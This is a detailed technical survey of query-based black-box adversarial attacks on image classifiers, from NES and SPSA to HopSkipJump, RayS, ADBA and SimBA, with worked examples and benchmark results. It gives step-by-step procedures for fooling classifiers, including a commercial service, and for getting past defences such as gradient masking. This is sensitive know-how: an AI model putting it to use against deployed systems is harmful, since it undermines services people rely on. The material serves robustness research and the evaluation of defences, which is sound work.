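Suppose an image has two pixel values, both 0.50. The target's score is 0.20, and the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (0.6, −0.2). The attacker sets σ to 0.1 and draws two random directions.

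| Direction u | F(x + σu) | F(x − σu) | Slope along u | Slope times u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | (0.50, 0.25) |
| (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.6 | (0.30, −0.90) |

The average of the last column is (0.40, −0.325). The magnitudes are wrong but both signs are right, and the projected gradient descent step uses only the signs. With a step size η of 0.01, the image becomes (0.51, 0.49) and the target's score rises to 0.208. The attacker saves no queries in this example, because four would also have been enough to measure both slopes exactly. The method helps only when there are far more pixel values than queries.

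In the targeted ImageNet test from the first section, where this attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each gradient estimate and a step size of 0.01. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or about 231 steps. That is roughly 2% of the queries needed to compute one full gradient by finite differences. Five steps in the same direction change a pixel value by the maximum allowed, 0.05, so most of the attack consisted of revising earlier changes.

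The earlier version reported a mean of 24,780 queries for the same task and success rate, more than twice the later median. A minority of difficult images probably accounts for much of the difference. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.6% and the mean was 4,910 queries. The researchers also made ten ImageNet pictures that usually kept the target label when rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. They did this by raising the label's average score over random rotations, using a limit of 0.1 and a mean of 3.78 million queries per picture. The earlier version included an attack on targets that return only a few scores, and the later one added an attack on targets that return only a label.

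Ilyas and colleagues say NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation, but they did not test it directly against ZOO. ZOO minimises L2 distance and NES keeps within an L-infinity limit, so a success for one may not count as a success for the other. ZOO also runs for a fixed number of iterations and keeps shrinking the perturbation after the label has changed, while NES stops at the first success. ZOO's attack on the bagel image took over 300 times as many queries as the median NES attack, which fits the claim, but Chen and colleagues had picked that image because it was difficult.

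### Why a poor estimate is enough

Twenty-five random directions give very little information about a gradient with 268,203 components, but the attacker only needs a step that raises the score. For a small step ηĝ, the score changes by about η times the inner product of ĝ and the true gradient (the sum of the products of their matching entries). If the score is close to linear around the image, each pair of queries contributes (u · ∇F)u to the estimate. The inner product of this contribution with the true gradient is (u · ∇F)², which can't be negative. In the example above, the estimate from the first pair had the wrong sign for the second pixel value, but following it would still have raised the score.

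In the linear model from the first section, which had 150,528 pixel values, all with weights of absolute value 0.1, a perfect step of 0.01 moved the score by 150.5. An NES estimate from 25 pairs gets the right sign for only about 50.5% of the pixel values, but that small surplus of correct signs still moves the score by about 1.5. A step of random noise typically moves it by 0.39, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The exact gradient moves the score about 100 times as far as the NES estimate but takes about 6,000 times as many queries. Because NES draws fresh directions at each step, the errors of successive steps partly cancel, while the progress adds up.

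The same model explains part of NES's advantage over coordinate descent. With 50 queries, coordinate descent measures the exact slopes of 25 pixel values. Moving each of them by 0.01 shifts the score by only 0.025, because the other 150,503 values stay fixed. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each value separately, so NES can move all of them at once and shift the score about 60 times as far with the same number of queries. Under an L2 limit the advantage disappears, because steps of equal L2 length move this model's score about equally far with either method.

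*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested how well an attack on an ImageNet classifier works when the gradient is inaccurate. The researchers computed the true gradient, kept the correct signs for a random 20% of the pixel values and chose the other signs by coin toss, so that about 60% were right. A single step of 0.05 then left more than 60% of 1,000 images misclassified. Some of those images may have been misclassified even without the step, but a single step is also much cruder than a full attack. The paper also proved that, when queries are few, NES comes close to the least-squares estimate, which has the smallest error possible for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Attackers do know, for instance, that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and later attacks used such prior knowledge to save queries.

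Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), several of whom had helped develop ZOO, accepted even rougher gradient estimates in *AutoZOOM*. The attack replaces ZOO's pixel-by-pixel slopes with slopes along random directions. It uses one random direction per step until it first succeeds, then averages the estimates from several to make the perturbation smaller. It also searches a reduced space, using either simple resizing or an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild images from a compressed form. With the autoencoder, AutoZOOM cut ZOO's mean number of queries by at least 93% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

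### SPSA and the testing of defences

Gradient estimates are also useful to people who have full access to a model but can't trust its gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used one to test defences. They chose simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method that James Spall had published in 1992. It differs from NES mainly in its random directions. A coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by δ, so all of them move by the same amount. If v is the resulting list of 1s and −1s, one pair of queries gives the estimate

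v · [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / 2δ.

The attack averages many such estimates, takes a step that lowers the margin and projects the image back into the permitted range.

These finite steps can get past gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it, and the value is 0.52. A tiny change makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it stops. If the attacker tries 0.57 and 0.47, the classifier sees 0.6 and 0.5, and the attacker can estimate the slope from the difference between its scores.

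One of the tested defences applied JPEG compression, which also involves rounding, to every image. Another, PixelDefend, first changes the image to make it more probable under a separate model. This takes so many computing steps that the gradient vanishes during backpropagation. The table gives the defended models' accuracy under attack, with L-infinity limits on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Defence | Images and limit | Earlier type of attack | SPSA |
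|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 51% |

The earlier attacks on the first two defences were transfer attacks built on the undefended model. Their failure showed only that the defended and undefended models had different weaknesses. The SPSA attack on PixelDefend was tested on 100 images because each query to that model was slow.

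Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, held up against SPSA. The attack was slightly weaker than projected gradient descent, and succeeded where gradient descent had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence of robustness far from conclusive. A failed attack may have been too weak to find adversarial examples that do exist.

They also compared SPSA, NES and ZOO on one ImageNet network, with the same 100 images and the same L-infinity limit. The network's accuracy was 75% without an attack. With the smallest number of queries per step, it fell to 29% under SPSA, 30% under NES and 72% under ZOO. With 32 times as many, it fell to zero under SPSA and NES and to 10% under ZOO. The choice between SPSA and NES therefore hardly mattered. The results support the claim that random directions save queries, although the ZOO in this test lacked importance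 sampling and the smaller attack space, and an L-infinity limit favours methods that change every pixel.

SPSA soon became a routine check. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents an open-source collection of attacks, recommends it for models whose gradients don't point in useful directions. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) describes using it to test whether a new kind of image classifier appeared robust only because its gradients were masked.

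## 2017 to 2025: attacks that see only the final label

Gradient estimation from scores fails when the attacker sees only labels. A small random change usually doesn't change the label, so the attacker can't tell whether it helped. If every noisy copy in an NES estimate receives the same label, the estimate is exactly zero, no matter how many queries the attacker sends.

The label changes only at the decision boundary, so the attacker has to find the boundary first. Lowd and Meek's spammer did this by starting with one message that the filter blocked and one that it let through. Label-only attacks on deep networks similarly start from an image that already receives a suitable label, however little it resembles the original, and then move it closer to the original.

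### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, presented the first direct label-only attack that worked on ImageNet classifiers. Their Boundary Attack is a random walk along the decision boundary:

1. Choose a starting image. For an untargeted attack, draw every pixel value at random, and repeat until the model gives a label other than the original's. For a targeted attack, take any picture that the model assigns to the target class.
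2. Step sideways. Draw a random direction, scale it to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and adjust the result so that its L2 distance from the original stays the same.
3. Query the model. If the new image is no longer adversarial, discard it and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise move it a small fraction ε of the way towards the original and query again. Keep the result only if it is still adversarial.
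5. Adjust δ and ε and return to step 2. Stop when ε has shrunk almost to zero.

For example, suppose an image has two values, x and y, with no limits on their range. The original is at (0, 0), and the label changes when x + y exceeds 2. The attacker's current image is at (2.2, 0). A sideways step to (2.1, 0.66) keeps the distance from the original at 2.2 and gives a sum of 2.76, so the image is still adversarial. Moving it 10% closer to the original gives (1.89, 0.59), with a sum of 2.48 and a distance of 1.98, so the attacker keeps it. A sideways step to (2.1, −0.66) would have given a sum of 1.44, and the attacker would have discarded it.

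The attack sets both step sizes from its own success rates. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of a sideways step, about half of these steps should stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the sideways step size δ is too large and the attack reduces it. Otherwise, the attack increases δ. It adjusts ε, the size of the steps towards the original, in the same way, based on how often those steps succeed. Progress slows as the image approaches the original, because ever smaller steps are needed to stay adversarial.

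Brendel and colleagues compared the final perturbations with those of three attacks that had full access to the gradients. One was DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The table gives the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values for untargeted attacks, in units that differ between columns.

| Attack | MNIST (10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (10⁻⁶) | ImageNet, VGG-19 (10⁻⁷) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 (10⁻⁷) |
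|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The Boundary Attack ranked first or second in every column of the comparison. The results may favor it slightly, because the researchers left Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings. In targeted attacks, Carlini and Wagner's method found smaller perturbations on all three networks tested. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 30% longer.

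The Boundary Attack could find very small perturbations from labels alone, but on ResNet-50 it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image. DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each. At Clarifai's price, 1.2 million queries would cost $2,880. Most of the queries go into shrinking a perturbation that people can already hardly see. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved toward a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would clearly recognize a cat, but the network still labeled the image a Dalmatian.

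Ten runs of the attack on the same image converged to two different perturbations of similar size, so the result is only a local minimum.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one that recognizes more than 500 brands and one that recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. The attack succeeded if the service reported another name or none. For a few pictures, including logos of Shell and SAP, the perturbations were about as small as on ImageNet. Most were 100 to 300 times as long, and some left slightly noticeable noise. The researchers chose the pictures themselves and reported no overall success rate, so the test shows only that the attack can work on a commercial service.

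### Gradient masking

The Boundary Attack's other advantage is that it never uses the model's gradients, so it can succeed against gradient masking, which makes gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove the examples. A defence can mask gradients, deliberately or accidentally, by rounding or by pushing parts of the network into a range where their output barely changes. Some training methods leave a plateau around each training image, where the scores hardly change until they drop sharply at the edge. Score-based attacks may then fail too, because small steps produce no measurable change in the scores.

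Defensive distillation is a well-known example. In the softmax function, it divides the logits z by a number T called the temperature:

score of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The designers train one network at a high temperature, then train a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the first one's scores at the same temperature. They then run the second network at a temperature of 1.

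The last step hides the gradient. Suppose T is 20 during training and the second network gives two classes logits of 40 and 0. Dividing the logits by 20 gives 2 and 0, which produce scores of 0.88 and 0.12. When T is 1, the second score is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the first rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic. Small changes to the image leave both scores as they were, and the computed gradient of the loss is zero.

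At first, defensive distillation seemed to cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner restored it to almost 100% by computing gradients from the logits instead of the scores. An attacker who sees only labels doesn't need this correction, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest. When Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on two distilled networks, its perturbations were about 8% longer than on the ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method failed on both distilled networks.

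### Robustness to noise as a score

Ilyas and colleagues, working at the same time, kept their gradient estimator but used a substitute for the missing score. They added different random noise to many copies of an image and measured the fraction that received the target label. If 40 of 50 copies receive it, the substitute score is 0.80. If a small change to the image raises the count to 45, the score rises to 0.90, so the change probably moved the image further into the target class's region.

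In symbols, the substitute score is

S(x) = E[R(x + δ)],

where δ changes each pixel value by a random amount between −μ and μ, and E is the average over this noise. If the attacker sees only the top label, R is in effect 1 when that label is the target and 0 otherwise. If the service returns a ranked list of labels without scores, R is larger the higher the target stands in the list.

S is flat unless the noise sometimes changes the label. Ilyas and colleagues used a μ of only 0.001, so the image had to lie very close to the boundary. They therefore started from a picture of the target class and repeatedly tightened the limit on its distance from the original, as far as they could without losing the target label. Between these reductions, they used NES to raise S. The L-infinity limit fell from 0.5 to 0.05.

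The substitute takes many queries and is imprecise. Each of the 50 noisy images in an NES estimate needs its own 50 copies, so one gradient estimate takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. With 50 copies and a true value of 0.80, the sampling error is typically about 0.06, which is larger than many small improvements. This helps explain why the median label-only attack in the first section took 2.7 million queries.

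### Searching over directions: OPT and Sign-OPT

Distance offers a better substitute for the score. In 2018, Cheng, Le and colleagues introduced an attack called OPT, which searches for the best direction in which to leave the original image. As Li and colleagues explain it, the attacker defines g(θ) as the distance from the original x₀ to the decision boundary along the direction θ:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ receives a wrong label,

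where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of θ. The direction with the smallest g leads to the closest adversarial example. The label jumps from one value to another, but g usually changes gradually as the direction turns, so an attacker can lower it step by step. Binary search gives the value of g for any direction that leads to a wrong label.

In the two-value example, the direction (1, 0) meets the boundary x + y = 2 at a distance of 2. Turning it slightly to (1, 0.1) reduces the distance to 1.83, while turning it to (1, −0.1) increases it to 2.23. The best direction is (1, 1), which has the shortest distance, 1.41. OPT tries random changes of direction, measures how much each one changes g, and combines the results into a gradient estimate, much as NES does with scores.

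Each measurement of g needs a binary search, which takes about ten queries to narrow an interval of length 1 to 0.001. Measuring the effect of a small change in direction needs even greater precision, because the two distances differ only slightly.

Sign-OPT, a later version, needs only the sign of each difference. If the attacker knows that the boundary lies at a distance of 2 along (1, 0), a single query shows whether it lies nearer or farther along (1, 0.1). The point at distance 2 in the new direction is about (1.99, 0.20). Its values add up to more than 2, so it receives a wrong label, and the boundary must be nearer. The attacker weights each change of direction by 1 if it brings the boundary nearer and by −1 if it moves the boundary farther away, then averages the weighted changes. This discards the size of each difference but replaces a binary search with one query.

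### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimated the gradient at the boundary. They pointed out that the Boundary Attack is wasteful because it discards every step that leaves the adversarial region, even though a failed step shows on which side the boundary lies. HopSkipJump uses both failed and successful steps.

Let S(x) be the negative of the margin, so that S is positive when the image is adversarial, negative when it isn't and zero on the boundary. The attacker can't see S, only its sign, φ(x), which is 1 for an adversarial image and −1 otherwise. From a point x on the boundary, the attacker takes a small step of length δ in a random direction u of length 1. Because S(x) is zero,

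S(x + δu) ≈ δ (∇S · u),

so the answer to the query is the sign of ∇S · u. It shows whether u points towards the adversarial side.

Now split u into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. If n is the gradient's direction, then u = an + w, where a is a number and w is perpendicular to n. The sign of a alone determines φ. For any given a, w and −w are equally likely, so the perpendicular parts cancel in the average. The parallel part contributes a times the sign of a, which is |a| and never negative. Therefore

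E[φ(x + δu) · u] ≈ E[|a|] · n,

which points along the gradient. The attacker averages over B random directions:

ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b.

The length of ĝ gives no information about how steep S is, but the attack needs only the direction. In the two-value example, suppose the attacker is on the boundary at (2, 0), uses a δ of 0.1 and happens to draw these four directions:

| Direction u | New point | Sum of its values | φ | φ times u |
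|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2.10, 0) | 2.10 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (2, −0.10) | 1.90 | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (2.06, −0.08) | 1.98 | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (2.08, −0.06) | 2.02 | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The average of the last column is (0.3, 0.3), which is exactly perpendicular to the boundary. This example uses convenient directions, and an average over only four would rarely be so accurate.

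Using signs instead of slopes makes the estimate only a little less accurate. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they agree, from 1 if they are the same to 0 if they are at right angles. For images with many pixel values and a locally flat boundary, an estimate from B signs has about 80% of the cosine with the true direction that an estimate from B exact slopes would have (the factor is √(2/π)). Labels are therefore nearly as useful as scores at the boundary, but they are useless far from it, so much of the difficulty is in reaching the boundary and staying near it.

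A full round of the attack runs as follows:

1. Search for the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the current adversarial image and the original, and stop just on the adversarial side.
2. Estimate the gradient direction from B random steps.
3. Move the image in that direction, further into the adversarial region. In round t, try a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t, and halve it until the result is adversarial.
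4. Return to step 1.

Suppose the attacker is at (2, 0) in round 2 and the original is at (0, 0). The distance between them is 2, so the step has length 2/√2, or 1.41, and leads to (3, 1). This point is farther from the original, but the line from it back to the original meets the boundary at (1.5, 0.5), where the distance is 1.58. With a perfect gradient, the next round would reduce the distance to 1.48, and the minimum is 1.41.

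Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If the image lies slightly inside the adversarial region, most of the random steps stay adversarial, and the average is largely noise. HopSkipJump therefore subtracts the mean answer from each φ. If 90 of 100 steps stay adversarial, the mean is 0.8, so those 90 directions get a weight of 0.2 and the other ten get −1.8. If all 100 stay adversarial, every weight is zero, which is correct because the queries revealed no direction. The binary search is also very precise, and takes 26 queries for a 224 by 224 colour image under L2 distance. The gradient estimate takes 100√t queries in round t, so 1,000 queries are enough for only about five rounds.

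Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that if the attacker knows the true gradient and the boundary is smooth, the procedure converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. This point need not be the closest one on the boundary. For L-infinity distance, the attack uses only the signs of the gradient estimate and returns to the boundary by limiting the change to each pixel value.

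The tests below compared three attacks by the median L2 distance of the adversarial images from the originals after a fixed number of queries. They used residual networks (a common design with shortcuts between layers), with 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet.

| Images and goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
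| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.84 after 20,000 queries, which is a typical change of about half a brightness level per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. The Boundary Attack needed more than a million queries to converge. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance was 2.30, already below the Boundary Attack's at 20,000. OPT did better than the Boundary Attack at 1,000 queries but worse at 20,000.

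Targeted attacks remained much harder. At 20,000 queries, the median targeted perturbation on ImageNet was 13 times as long as the untargeted one. With full access to the model, Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack achieved 0.96, and HopSkipJump could not match that within 25,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that the difficulty comes partly from the starting picture, because an arbitrary picture of the target class may lead the attack to a poor local minimum.

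They also used HopSkipJump to test defences on MNIST. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, it succeeded against defensive distillation on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. Against a network trained on adversarial examples using Mądry and colleagues' method, it succeeded on only 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for a gradient-based attack that takes many small steps. Masked gradients would have made the gradient-based attack fail while the label-only attack succeeded on most images. The small gap suggests that this network's robustness was mostly genuine, at least within that limit.

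### GeoDA and SurFree

Other attacks saved queries by assuming more about the boundary's shape. GeoDA, which Rahmati and colleagues published in 2020, treats the boundary near the original image as flat. The shortest route from the original to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the attack estimates that direction from labels and follows it from the original. In the two-value example, a perfect estimate at (2, 0) would lead to (1, 1), the closest point on the boundary, whereas HopSkipJump's round reached only (1.5, 0.5). On a curved boundary the advantage is smaller, and the attacker has to repeat the estimate from the new point.

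SurFree, by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021), searches for closer adversarial images without estimating a gradient. It picks a random direction at right angles to the line segment from the original image to the current boundary point, and searches the plane that the two directions define. If the boundary is flat, the closest boundary point in that plane lies on the circle that has the segment as its diameter. In the example, this circle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1, and passes through (1, 1). The attacker tests points on the circle, so each query can directly produce a closer adversarial image, whereas HopSkipJump uses at least 100 queries to estimate a gradient before it moves.

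### RayS and ADBA

If the attacker measures perturbations by L-infinity distance, there are far fewer directions to consider. In a linear model, as the first section showed, the most damaging perturbation changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount, up or down. RayS, which Chen and Gu published in 2020, searches only among such directions. Each one is a list of 1s and −1s, and the attacker looks for the list with the shortest distance to the boundary:

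1. Start with a list of 1s, which makes every pixel value brighter.
2. Divide the list into two blocks. Reverse all the signs in one block, measure the new distance to the boundary and keep the change if the distance is shorter. Then do the same with the other block.
3. Divide each block in half and repeat with the smaller blocks.

For example, suppose an image has four pixel values and a margin of 0.6, and brightening each value by r changes the margin by −3r, −2r, +r and +2r respectively. With all signs positive, the margin falls by 2r in total and reaches zero at r = 0.30. Reversing the last two signs as a block corrects both at once. The margin then falls by 8r, and the distance to the decision boundary drops to 0.075. Large blocks save queries in the same way on real images whenever neighbouring pixel values should move in the same direction.

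RayS still measures the distance to the boundary by binary search. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) noticed that this precision is often unnecessary, because the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. Their attack, *ADBA* (Approximation Decision Boundary Approach), uses the same blocks as RayS but tests two candidate directions at the same distance. If only one produces a wrong label, that direction is better.

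Suppose the best distance so far is 0.30, and two new directions reach the boundary at 0.11 and 0.19, though the attacker doesn't know these two distances. Both directions produce a wrong label at 0.30, so the attacker tries both at 0.15, where only the first does. After these four queries, the attacker keeps the first direction and records its distance as 0.15, although the boundary is at 0.11. If both directions had failed at 0.30, the attacker would have discarded them after two queries.

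The best distance to test is the median of the likely distances. If each direction independently has a probability p of producing a wrong label at the tested distance, the probability that exactly one of the two does is 2p(1 − p). This peaks at one half when p = 0.5, which is the case at the median. The attacker then needs an average of two tests, or four queries. A refined version, ADBA-md, estimates the median from a curve that the researchers fitted to measured distances. The measured distances cluster near the current best distance, so the median lies above the midpoint. In experiments, ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for the version that tests midpoints.

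Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on six ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images for each, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
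| ADBA | 99.1% | 794 | 332 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 686 | 273 |

The query counts for the first three attacks must exclude failures, since otherwise their means would be much closer to 10,000. HopSkipJump's median of 401 therefore covers only the easiest eighth of the images. The comparison between RayS and ADBA is more reliable because both succeeded on nearly every image. Across the six networks, ADBA-md's mean query count was 42% to 63% of RayS's. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the two versions of ADBA succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%.

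HopSkipJump's low success rate is hard to reconcile with its developers' results. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 untargeted queries, so more than half of their images were well within the limit of 0.05. The two tests used different images and possibly different versions of the network, which may explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues may also have run the version of HopSkipJump that minimises L2 distance, which would put it at a disadvantage under an L-infinity limit. The gain of RayS and ADBA over HopSkipJump is therefore less certain than it appears in the table, and the experiment does not show how well either would do in targeted attacks.

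## 2018 to 2024: saving queries with prior knowledge and random search

NES is already close to the best gradient estimate an attacker can make without prior knowledge, so saving queries requires such knowledge. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues identified two kinds. The gradient changes little from one step of an attack to the next, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

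### Similar steps and similar neighbours

To test the first idea, the researchers ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. An NES estimate from 25 pairs of queries has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient of Inception v3. An estimate therefore remains almost as useful at the next step, and the attacker can add to it instead of replacing it.

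To test the second, they divided the gradient into square tiles and replaced the values in each tile with their average. The result stayed fairly close to the original gradient even when the tiles were large. An attacker can therefore estimate one number per colour in each tile. A grid of 50 by 50 tiles requires 7,500 numbers, about a thirty-sixth of Inception v3's 268,203 pixel values. The cosine between a random estimate and the gradient being estimated is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of unknowns, so the same queries give a cosine about six times as high with the tiled gradient. The tiled gradient only partly agrees with the true one, which reduces the gain. If their cosine is 0.5, the net gain is threefold.

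The attack combines both ideas through bandit optimisation, a framework for repeated choices in which the player learns only the result of the option they chose. It works as follows:

1. Keep a running estimate v of the gradient, with one entry per tile and colour. Start with zeros.
2. Draw a random direction u and form two candidate estimates, v + δu and v − δu.
3. Enlarge both candidates to the size of the image, move the image a tiny distance along each, and query the model with the two results.
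4. Shift v towards the candidate that raised the loss more, in proportion to the difference.
5. Move the image one step along v, keep it within the distance limit, and return to step 2 without resetting v.

If the loss is nearly linear around the image, v cancels out when the attacker compares the two candidates, and step 4 adds the same information as one NES pair. The bandit attack saves queries because it takes a step after every pair and keeps its estimate for later steps, whereas NES averages many pairs to get an estimate, uses it for one step and discards it.

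The researchers compared the attacks on Inception v3, using 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives results for untargeted attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The last column covers only the images on which NES succeeded.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Mean queries, same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, earlier steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
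| Bandit, earlier steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The second attack's mean is slightly higher than that of NES because it also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, the second attack used 30% fewer queries than NES, and the full bandit attack used 59% fewer. Under an L2 limit, the full attack failed on 15.5% of images, compared with 34.4% for NES. On the images where NES succeeded, it averaged 999 queries, compared with 2,938 for NES.

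### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the gradient estimate. Their attack, SimBA, is a form of random search, in which the attacker proposes a random change, queries the model and keeps the change only if it helps. SimBA takes its changes from an orthonormal basis, a set of directions that all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The simplest such basis has one direction for each pixel value. An untargeted attack runs as follows:

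1. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
2. Add εq to the image and query the model. If the true class's score falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise subtract εq from the image instead and query again. If the score falls this time, keep that change, and if not, leave the image as it was.
4. Return to step 1 until the label changes.

A targeted attack keeps the changes that raise the target class's score. SimBA skips the second query of a pair when the first succeeds, so it averaged 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction. Because the directions are at right angles to each other, the perturbation's L2 size after T accepted changes is ε√T, by Pythagoras's theorem, where ε is the step size. With a step of 0.2, the L2 size is 2 after 100 accepted changes and 4 after 400.

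A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses patterns that extend across the whole image. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, describes an image as a sum of cosine waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly from pixel to pixel. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds higher ones only after it has used all of those.

Low frequencies help because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Suppose a row of four pixels has the gradient (4, 3, −3, −4). A step along a single pixel has a slope of at most 4. A step of the same length along the slowly changing direction (½, ½, −½, −½) has a slope of (4 + 3 + 3 + 4)/2 = 7, while one along the quickly changing direction (½, −½, ½, −½) has a slope of only 1. In a test on a ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a direction lowered the true class's score for 98% of the low-frequency directions and 73%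 of the single-pixel ones.

Guo and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 |
| Bandit | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 |
| SimBA | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| SimBA-DCT | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |

A few difficult images raise these means; the medians were 944 queries for SimBA and 582 for SimBA-DCT. In targeted attacks, the medians were 7,038 and 4,854. SimBA eventually succeeded on every image in those attacks, but SimBA-DCT failed on about 2.5% of them after 60,000 queries, apparently because low-frequency patterns alone can't produce the target label for some images. Using low frequencies also didn't help on CIFAR-10, where the images are only 32 pixels wide and both versions needed a little over 300 queries on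 average.

### Searching over signs

SimBA limits L2 distance. Under an L-infinity limit, the most damaging changes to a deep network's input resemble those for a linear model. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, found that projected gradient descent, run to convergence on CIFAR-10, left most pixel values at either end of their permitted range. The attacker therefore only has to choose whether to raise or lower each value by the maximum amount.

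Their attack starts by lowering every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount. It divides the perturbation into large blocks, 32 pixels wide on ImageNet, and measures how much the loss would rise if it raised each block instead. It then raises the blocks that would increase the loss most, checks whether lowering any of them again would increase it further, and splits each block into four smaller ones.

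To save queries, the attack assumes that flipping one block can only reduce the gain from flipping the others. Suppose that flipping three blocks separately would raise the loss by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. After flipping the first, the attacker measures the second again and gets 0.4. Under the assumption, the third can add at most 0.3, so the attacker flips the second without measuring the third again. Moon and colleagues showed with a counterexample that the assumption can fail, so the attack may miss the best block.

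In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, it succeeded on 98.5% of the images with a mean of 722 queries, compared with 94.9% and 1,030 for the bandit attack. The gap was larger in targeted attacks:

| Targeted attack | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.7% | 12,650 |
| Bandit | 92.3% | 18,642 |
| Parsimonious | 99.9% | 5,373 |

In these targeted attacks, the bandit attack did worse than NES. Ilyas and colleagues had not published targeted results, so Moon and colleagues chose the bandit attack's settings themselves, and better settings may exist. Still, the bandit attack's query savings may not carry over to targeted attacks. The parsimonious attack has only one setting, the initial block size.

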